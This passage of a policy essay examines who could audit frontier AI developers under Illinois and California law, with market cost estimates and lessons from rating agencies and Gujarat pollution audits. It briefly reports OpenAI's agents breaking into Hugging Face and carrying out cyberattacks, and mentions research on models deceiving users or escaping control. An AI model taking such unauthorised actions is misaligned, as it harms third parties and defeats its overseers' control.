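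Illinois mainly requires attestation. California's registry likewise covers audits of compliance, so an organization that only tests models would apparently not have to register. But SB 813 defines an IVO by its skill at assessing a model's risks and lets it register without auditing compliance with state law. An evaluator could therefore have a good chance of becoming an IVO in California but struggle to qualify as an auditor in Illinois.

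### Specialist evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is one of the best-known evaluators. It measures how long and difficult a task AI models can complete on their own, and studies whether they could escape human control. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to report on what had happened. METR said it took no payment, but OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of tokens (the units of text by which developers charge for their models) that the investigation used, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026).

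CNBC reports that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and in August 2026 announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR and Anthropic are discussing a trial in which METR would use its own money to place evaluators inside Anthropic.

The Malackowskis argue that the law's independence rule excludes many evaluators because they do research with the companies they would examine. This seems too strong, since by their own account the law forbids a shared financial interest, which a research project need not create. Free credits are a harder case, and Illinois may have to decide whether they count as a shared financial interest. METR's bigger problem is that it has experience testing models but not signing opinions under auditing standards. It could learn to do that, but its researchers might prefer to keep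 testing models.

Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their users, and Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave. Both have similar strengths and would face much the same obstacle. Redwood Research, which has also worked with OpenAI, studies how to stop untrustworthy AI systems from doing damage. CNBC describes most evaluators as small nonprofits, so few could lead an audit of a company with thousands of employees.

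Vals AI is a business that builds benchmarks to measure how well models do industry-specific tasks. It grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced a $40 million funding round in August. It has the money to expand into audits, but testing whether a model can do useful work for an industry is very different from testing whether it could help someone attack a power grid.

Evaluating a model properly takes expertise in fields such as cybersecurity, privacy, mental health and physical safety, according to guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that the guidelines also call for auditors to examine the incentives inside AI companies. An organization with 30 or even 50 employees can hardly cover all of this alone.

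### Accountants, consultants and certification bodies

Large accounting firms such as EY and KPMG know how to audit an organization against written rules, and both already do so for online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Illinois wording also favors them because it uses the accountants' own phrase, "generally accepted auditing standards." However, that phrase normally refers to the rules for auditing financial statements, and American accountants have separate standards for attesting to compliance with other rules. The firms can afford to hire the frontier AI experts they would need, but the Malackowskis think it will be harder to fit these experts' work into an audit method.

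The independence rule could cause more trouble. PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, so it would be hard to argue that the two share no financial interest. Other large firms have commercial partnerships with AI developers. With only four firms of this size and a handful of developers, a strict reading of the rule could leave some developers with very little choice of auditor.

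Accenture, a consulting company that began as part of Arthur Andersen, has similar ties. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside Anthropic to test its safeguards and assess how its models behave. Anthropic is paying for this directly. Accenture and Anthropic had also formed a joint business group in December 2025 to sell services based on Anthropic's models. Developers will pay all of their auditors, so Illinois cannot treat an ordinary audit fee as a forbidden interest, but a joint sales effort looks much more like one.

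Certification bodies such as BSI and the TÜV companies have fewer ties of this kind, and their fees come from thousands of clients in many industries. They can certify that an organization meets ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, by examining its policies, responsibilities and records. This is close to what Illinois requires. But a company can manage its AI in an orderly way and still build a dangerous model, and these assessors have little experience with frontier models. SB 813 might help them because it directs California's agency to accept existing audits and assessments that meet its requirements, so that companies don't have to duplicate work.

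### Security testers and insurers

Security-testing companies try to break into their clients' systems, with permission, and report the weaknesses they find. Illinois requires a safety framework to cover cybersecurity, so an auditor will probably need their help to judge whether a thief could steal a model. Most of these companies work mainly for banks, software makers and other ordinary businesses. A few, such as Irregular, specialize in frontier AI. Irregular raised $80 million in 2025 and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Security-testing companies could do part of an Illinois audit, but to lead one they would first have to learn how to examine a safety committee.

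Insurers would make poor auditors under the Illinois law, because an insurer that covers a developer loses money when the developer's models cause harm, which gives it a financial interest in the developer. The AI Frontiers essay instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would check the risks with their own capital at stake. An insurer that overlooked a danger would have to pay for its mistake, which an auditor seldom does. But insurers normally set prices from a record of past losses, and AI has not yet caused enough disasters to provide one. The worst disasters would also cost more than any insurer could pay. In 2025 some American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies, which suggests they are reluctant to take on this risk.

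No single type of organization fits the Illinois law well. The most practical solution is probably a joint audit, in which an accounting firm or certification body signs the opinion and hires an evaluator and a security tester for the technical work. The law appears to allow this, since it calls for experience with people who have the technical expertise. The evaluators would be subcontractors, and the signing firm would decide how much testing to buy.

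### An illustrative estimate of the market

No developer has yet paid for an Illinois audit, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose the law covers eight developers. If ten people spend twelve 40-hour weeks on each audit and their firm charges $400 an hour, an audit costs about $2 million and the market is worth about $16 million a year. The market would be worth $3 million with six developers and a $500,000 fee, or $60 million with twelve developers and a $5 million fee.

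Stricter rules would create more work for auditors. The June draft of the federal bill required two audits a year. California's experts want independent testing throughout a model's life, which might mean a permanent team of ten people at each developer. At $500,000 a person, that team would cost $5 million a year. Another $2 million would buy enough computing for five investigations the size of METR's.

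| Illustrative scenario | Yearly cost per developer | Total for eight developers |
|---|---|---|
| One audit a year, as in Illinois | $2 million | $16 million |
| An audit every six months | $4 million | $32 million |
| One audit a year and a permanent testing team | $9 million | $72 million |

Developers could afford any of these audits. A $2 million audit would cost 0.4 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025 and has grown since, so the same audit would cost it less than 0.01 per cent of revenue, and the $9 million audit less than 0.05 per cent.

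The market looks small from the suppliers' side too. The $16 million is less than a quarter of what donors promised METR in six months, and less than 0.2 per cent of the revenue of KPMG's American firm. At 1,800 working hours a year, the eight audits would provide full-time work for about 21 people. Firms would need more than that because many developers will want audits at the same time of year, but Illinois alone will not support a large profession.

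### Which demand would survive repeal

Much of the demand for testing does not depend on any law. Developers let outsiders test their models before Illinois passed its law, partly to find dangers they had missed and partly because few people take a company's word for its own safety. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Donors also pay for much of METR's work and could continue if Illinois repealed its law. But METR needs access to unreleased models for some of its most useful tests, and without a legal duty a developer could withdraw that access at any time.

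Business customers want other kinds of assurance. A hospital that buys an AI system needs to know that the system keeps patients' records confidential and gives accurate answers. Anthropic obtained ISO 42001 certification in January 2025, three years before the first Illinois audits are due, and many software companies buy outside security reports because customers ask for them. Vals AI's benchmarks help buyers compare models. The hospital has much less reason to pay for evidence that the system cannot help a stranger make a weapon, because most of that harm would fall on other people. Customer demand would therefore keep certifiers and security testers in work, but would pay for little testing of catastrophic risk.

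The Malackowskis point to Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator opened in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical equipment. Fires were common and insurers paid for the damage, so they had good reason to want the equipment tested whether or not a law required it. Insurers could create similar demand for AI testing if they sold a lot of cover for AI harms, but they do not yet sell much.

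Lawsuits may be a stronger source of demand for audits. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. A developer that expects to be sued may want an outside report showing that it took care. SB 813 would still make an audit relevant evidence in California if Illinois repealed its mandate. Mondaq also advises investors to ask whether a company has had its AI audited before they invest in it. But a report with bad findings could help the other side in court, so some developers might prefer not to commission one.

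If the law stopped requiring audits, the yearly signed opinion on whether a developer followed its own framework would be the easiest thing to give up. Few of the American companies that are exempt from the audit of internal controls choose to pay for one. Frontier developers face more public suspicion, so more of them might keep commissioning the opinion, but they would be free to narrow the auditor's questions, skip a year or keep an unfavourable opinion private.

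A developer that invites evaluators in to find its mistakes may well learn more from them than one that needs their sign-off to meet a legal deadline. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. However, the developers that most need checking are the least likely to volunteer for an assessment.

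## Whether AI auditors would defend safety rules

AI evaluators became politically active before any law gave them work. The first compulsory frontier audits, in Illinois, begin in 2028, so nobody has yet had to defend a frontier audit law that their income depends on. Evaluators' public demands give some idea of how they might behave, and older audit markets suggest what could change once developers have to pay evaluators.

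### What evaluators have asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations, published the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* on 18 September 2026. The signatories welcomed developers' promises to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and set conditions. An evaluator should not belong to an AI company or do other significant business with one, its pay should not depend on its findings, and it should control what it publishes. Each company should admit several evaluators and let them say where they disagree. According to Jefferson Public Radio, more than 200 people signed, including a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

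The signatories addressed these conditions to companies, not legislators. Other evaluators have come closer to politics. In the same month, a new AI evaluation group officially launched in New York before United Nations officials, and Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote California's SB 813, gave the closing remarks. In May, Apollo Research (2026) argued that tests of frontier models must be rigorous and hard to game, especially where people could lose control of an AI system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) went further, proposing that governments require audits when they buy AI and create a body to supervise auditors. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organizations that could do such audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce.

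Advocacy groups have been more visible than evaluators in fights over particular bills. Fathom, for example, backed SB 813 and helped draft the FRONTIER Act. One reason evaluators have been less visible is that many are charities, and American law limits how much charities can lobby.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The Center for AI Safety, a research charity, dealt with the limit on lobbying by charities by setting up a separate lobbying arm. That arm co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that would have required large developers to hire outside auditors. The charity's director, Dan Hendrycks, testified for the bill on 2 July 2024. Later that month Gray Swan, an AI safety tools company he had co-founded, announced its public launch.

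Brandon Gorrell of Pirate Wires, an online magazine hostile to the bill, accused Hendrycks of helping to write a law that would create customers for his own company, Gray Swan. Hendrycks replied that the bill required audits like PwC's, which check whether a company did what it had promised, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. Gorrell answered that developers might still buy Gray Swan's tools to produce the test results an auditor would look for. The point was fair, but he did not show that Hendrycks supported the bill for money.

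Hendrycks soon said he would give up his stake in the company. In *Problems in the AI Eval Political Economy*, the AI policy researcher Leicht says the episode still arguably lost the bill a lot of support. This is hard to confirm. The legislature passed the bill in August with its audit requirement, and Newsom gave other reasons in his veto message, mainly that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

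### Asking for a rule and defending one

Evaluators who asked for an audit law in 2026 were not opposing their clients. Anthropic and OpenAI had just promised to admit outside evaluators, and developers can benefit from a wider debate about testing. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use evaluations to steer governments towards voluntary standards. They quote Anthropic's response to SB 1047, in which Dario Amodei called the "nascency" of evaluation science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

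Defending a law would be different, because the companies that pay for the audits would probably be the ones attacking it. In Coate and Morris's model, auditors should fight harder once a law is in force, since they will have hired and trained people for the work. But American accountants objected only mildly when the SEC proposed to exempt most of their clients from audits of internal controls, which the accountants had been doing for years.

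Auditors may first be tested by a proposal to delay or narrow the rules rather than repeal them. A legislator could try to postpone the Illinois audits from 2028 to 2030, or to raise the revenue threshold from $500 million to $5 billion. An auditor with six clients might lose two under the higher threshold, and would have to decide whether to testify against a change that all six wanted.

### What a commercial sector could add

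Most evaluators rely on some mix of donations, developers' fees and free access to models. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls this arrangement brittle, because small assessors can easily come to depend on the companies they assess. Compulsory audits would bring steadier income, some of which could pay for lobbyists and lawyers. A trade association of audit companies could lobby more freely than a charity. Apollo Research, an evaluator, suggested in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) that profits could also fund research into better tests.

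Auditors could also give legislators information they need. They see how several companies work, while each developer mostly knows its own practices, so they could tell a committee what an audit costs and which promises developers tend to break. Without auditors, lawmakers rely heavily on the developers for information. The R Street Institute warns that big AI companies can use this advantage in knowledge to shape rules in ways that burden smaller competitors.

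However, evaluators sometimes speak openly about the limits of their tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn from a test how a model will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, says that evaluating systems in which several AI agents interact is "a mess." Legislators should hear this, but opponents of an audit law could also use it as an argument, so a company that sells audits would have a reason to be less candid.

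The weakest part of the case is the hope that auditors would be spread across many districts, as ethanol producers are. In the illustrative estimate for Illinois, eight audits would provide full-time work for about 21 people, and the specialist evaluators are concentrated in a few cities such as San Francisco and London. Accounting firms have offices in every state, but hardly any of their staff would depend on frontier audits. Support across many districts would require broader rules, such as compulsory audits of the AI that hospitals, banks and employers use.

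### A few customers with a lot of money

Frontier audits would reverse the pattern Olson described, because perhaps eight very rich companies would pay for them. In 2025, investors and executives from the AI industry put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws. At the illustrative estimate of $16 million a year, Illinois audits would take about six years to bring in that much revenue.

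Evaluators also need developers to give them access to unreleased models, which they cannot buy elsewhere. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember behind both of the state's new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

Developers have used this power to bargain over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, from two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish because they feared trade secrets would reach rivals. A contract seen by Reuters can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications,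 but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports.

The best counterargument is that a legal duty to hire auditors would strengthen their position. Today a developer that dislikes an evaluator can refuse to admit any evaluator at all. In Illinois it will have to hire an auditor, and any replacement will have to meet the same rules. Developers may also see little reason to oppose such a cheap audit, and some may want their rivals to be audited.

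This is a good reason to expect fewer attacks on the law, but much weaker evidence that auditors would speak up if an attack came, because a developer could still choose a quieter firm the following year. Evaluators funded by donations, as METR largely is, would have more freedom to object, though they too could lose access to developers' models.

### Protecting the audit instead of safety

An auditor could defend its fees without defending safety. Suppose a developer removes from its framework a promise to test whether each model can help with biological weapons. The auditor then has one fewer promise to check and may charge the same fee. If it does, it has no commercial reason to complain, even though the public has lost a protection.

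Auditors might also resist improvements to auditing. In the illustrative estimate, ten people spend twelve weeks on each audit. If software cut this to three weeks and fees fell in proportion, the revenue from eight audits would drop from about $16 million to $4 million. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their work where they can and to monitor AI systems continuously, because a yearly report may be out of date within days. A firm with a large staff trained for yearly visits might argue that the new tools were not ready.

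Even donor-funded evaluators have incentives that differ somewhat from the public's. Leicht argues that frightening results about what a model can do attract journalists and donors, and also make developers look good, since they can present a model's danger as a sign of its power. Careful work on how often a model actually misbehaves gets less attention.

Defenders of audits can answer that it is easier to improve an imperfect audit than to bring back an abolished one. While audits are required, auditors keep their staff and their access to the companies, whereas New Hampshire may struggle to find anyone willing to rebuild its inspection programme. The law can also have a body other than the auditors set the audit standard. The PCAOB's 2007 standard, for example, reduced the work that auditors could bill for. This reply is convincing where such a body exists, but Illinois has none for AI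 auditors.

### The lesson of the credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. The largest, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, get most of their rating fees from the borrowers that issue the bonds. American regulators also wrote ratings into their rules, for example to limit what some funds could hold, so a rating was nearly essential for many issuers.

Before 2008, banks packaged risky mortgages into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. The policy researcher Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a bank that disliked one agency's rating would go to a more lenient agency. A strict agency lost business immediately, while the penalties for lenience came about a decade later and never threatened an agency's survival. The government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83 per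 cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

Scholl expects AI verifiers to compete in the same way, by meeting the government's minimum as quickly and cheaply as possible. Buyers of AI may not prevent this. Someone who buys a building wants strict fire inspections because their own building might burn. But much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people other than its buyers, so some buyers would accept a lenient verifier.

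The R Street Institute, which prefers private governance, replies that a verifier whose approval meant nothing would lose credibility and then customers. Arthur Andersen's clients did abandon it after Enron. But Scholl points out that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left, and that accountants for FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000. A threat to revoke an AI verifier's licence would also be hard to carry out. If only three firms could do the work, removing one would leave eight developers to choose between two.

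Lenience may help a rule survive. Employers had little reason to campaign against New York's hiring audits because they could easily avoid them, and a developer would have little reason to oppose an audit that it always passed. Auditors who wanted a steady income without conflict might accept lenient audits, at least until a disaster showed that their opinions were unreliable.

In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a board assign rating agencies to new securities, a plan the agencies opposed. The final law left the decision to the SEC after a study, and the SEC never introduced the system, so issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities.

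### An interest that opponents can see

Opponents of an audit law can attack it just by pointing out who profits, as Gorrell did with Gray Swan, even if they cannot show that auditors are dishonest. Leicht expects them to do this again, because the donors who fund many evaluators also fund groups that lobby for mandatory evaluations.

People who want stricter oversight make similar complaints. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes the Forum's members as closely tied to the AI industry and to charities in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with its money. Its example is the chief executive of one member, Guidelight, who previously advised OpenAI and directed a donor's AI programme.

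The Forum also has an independence standard called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman objects that the standard's employment check misses pending job offers, and that the standard has no way to stop evaluators from softening a report to get access next time. A rule on job offers should be easy to add, but the problem of future access is harder, since no declaration of interests can remove an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

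The best defence of evaluators is that their links prove little about their work. A commenter on *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks critics to attack specific decisions instead, but also takes seriously the worry that evaluators keep quiet to protect their access. Visible self-interest does not always ruin a cause, either, as Iowa's ethanol plants show by supporting a fuel mandate in which they have an obvious interest.

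AI auditors have no equivalent of the farm-state senators who protect ethanol producers, so they would depend more on their reputation. Leicht suggests that evaluators become ordinary businesses that sell tests and let others argue for making them compulsory. This would probably make the rule's supporters more credible, but it would also keep the people with the strongest financial reason to support the rule from arguing for it. Auditors would then need allies among the public. In a spring 2026 survey, roughly three in four Californians said that government should require testing of advanced models, which is a promising start if someone can organize them.

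### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the high court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, set up a system in which polluting plants chose and paid private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator over two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

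In an experiment with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, researchers picked 233 at random for a new auditing system. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of proper measurements and left a modest profit. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

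Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit on particulates, the dust and soot in smoke, when 59 per cent actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, so the difference did not come from picking better people. Plants audited under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

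This is much stronger evidence than a comparison with the rating agencies, because plants got one system or the other at random. But the economists changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much randomly assigning auditors would achieve without the new fee or the repeat measurements.

Chimney smoke is also easier to check than a safety framework. A second engineer can measure the same chimney, and a second evaluator could give a model the same 100 hacking problems, but two honest auditors might disagree about whether a company's precautions were adequate. Random assignment would protect auditors less in a market of eight developers, because an auditor would know it was likely to be assigned to the same company again and might want to sell that company something else in the meantime.

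### Would honest auditors fight harder?

Assigning auditors at random would remove one of the most likely reasons for them to stay silent. A firm could testify against a developer and still audit it, or another developer, later. Auditors would also share an interest in the total amount of work, since none could gain by pleasing a client. But they would depend on the agency that assigned them, so they might keep quiet when the government wanted to weaken the rule, as American accountants have reason to do with the SEC.

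Auditors would have a larger stake in keeping safety rules in force if a central fund paid them. If the rules were repealed, a developer that values audits might keep buying them, but a public fund would stop paying at once. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A pool would also be easier for opponents to weaken. Legislators could freeze the fee for ten years and let inflation reduce the amount of auditing it pays for, without voting to abolish audits.

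Repeat checks would make auditing riskier and less profitable, so some firms might care less about keeping the work. Henry suggested that this had already happened among accountants who audit public companies. But the checks would also produce evidence about whether audits find real problems, which auditors would badly need if they were accused of running a racket.

Rules against conflicts of interest would have mixed effects on auditors' defence of safety rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for people who move between auditors and developers. An evaluator who could not take a job at OpenAI for two years would have more reason to care whether evaluation remained a good career. Banning audit firms from doing other business with developers would make them more dependent on audit fees. But it might drive away the big accounting firms, which have the most lawyers and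 lobbying experience, and leave small specialists to defend the rules.

Together, these reforms would make auditors more willing to challenge developers but more vulnerable to a hostile government. That tradeoff seems good while a legislature supports the rule, but it would have been a bad one in New Hampshire, where the state itself wanted to end the inspections.

### Who would choose and pay

The main proposals for AI auditing would each create different defenders:

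| Proposal | Must developers take part? | Who chooses and pays? | Main check on lenience | Likeliest defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Yes | Developers | Government licences | Licensed private regulators |
| Fathom's model | No, but they get legal protection if they do | Developers | Government licences | Developers and verifiers |
| LawAI essay | Yes | Developers buy insurance | Insurers pay for disasters | Insurers |
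| Brundage and colleagues | Buyers and insurers would press them to | Developers, until someone finds a better system | Accreditation and a supervisor of auditors | Auditors and their reports' users |
| Public auditors | Yes | Government, partly with industry fees | Public accountability | The agency and outside supporters |

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed licensed private regulators. Scholl notes that these regulators could impose meaningful penalties on a developer. Fathom's verifiers could only withhold approval, and they would lose a client by doing so. A regulator that could fine its customers would be more useful, but those customers would have more reason to want it abolished.

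Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, written while he was a fellow at Fathom, sets out a voluntary system. Developers that meet a private body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over what users do with their models, which could give them a reason to defend the system. If a developer faced a 1 per cent chance each year of having to pay $5 billion in damages, this protection would be worth about $50 million a year to it, far more than the $2 million it might pay for an audit.

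The developer would be defending its protection from lawsuits, though, and would prefer the least demanding verifier. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against verifiers lowering their standards to attract developers. Leicht argues in The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that the protection only attracts developers if they fear liability, so supporters of the system would have a reason to leave liability law unpredictable. The final version of California's SB 813 avoids most of these problems because it gives developers much less protection, but that also leaves them little to defend.

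If AI insurance were compulsory, as the AI Frontiers essay proposes, insurers would be powerful allies in defending safety rules, because they have customers and lobbyists in every state. But they would defend them only if they found the business profitable, and their reluctance to cover AI makes that doubtful.

Brundage and colleagues' proposal depends less on a single law. They propose four levels of assurance, from limited checks based largely on a company's own information to audits that could rule out serious deception. They say the two highest levels are not yet feasible. If government buyers and insurers asked for these audits, auditors would still have work after a legislature repealed a mandate. By Coate and Morris's reasoning, this outside demand would also make each mandate less valuable to the auditors.

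### Public auditors

Government inspectors could do the audits themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit systems, including those for aircraft, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies were more involved where mistakes could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks were uncertain, where checking was costly and where auditors saw sensitive information. In aviation, public bodies help design the checks, gather the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private firms gather and judge the evidence under government supervision.

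Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of frontier models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could do most audits of governance and security under public supervision. This recommendation is more a reasoned judgement than a finding, because the study describes who does the work in each industry but does not measure which system works best. They roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff.

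Public auditors would not lose a client by reporting a violation, and nobody could accuse them of lobbying for fees. But they could not campaign for their budget as freely as a company can. Congress left the Dodd-Frank Act in force but underfunded the agencies that had to carry it out, and a legislature could do the same to an AI inspectorate. Private auditors working alongside the inspectors could publicly protest the cuts, as long as their fees did not come out of the same budget.
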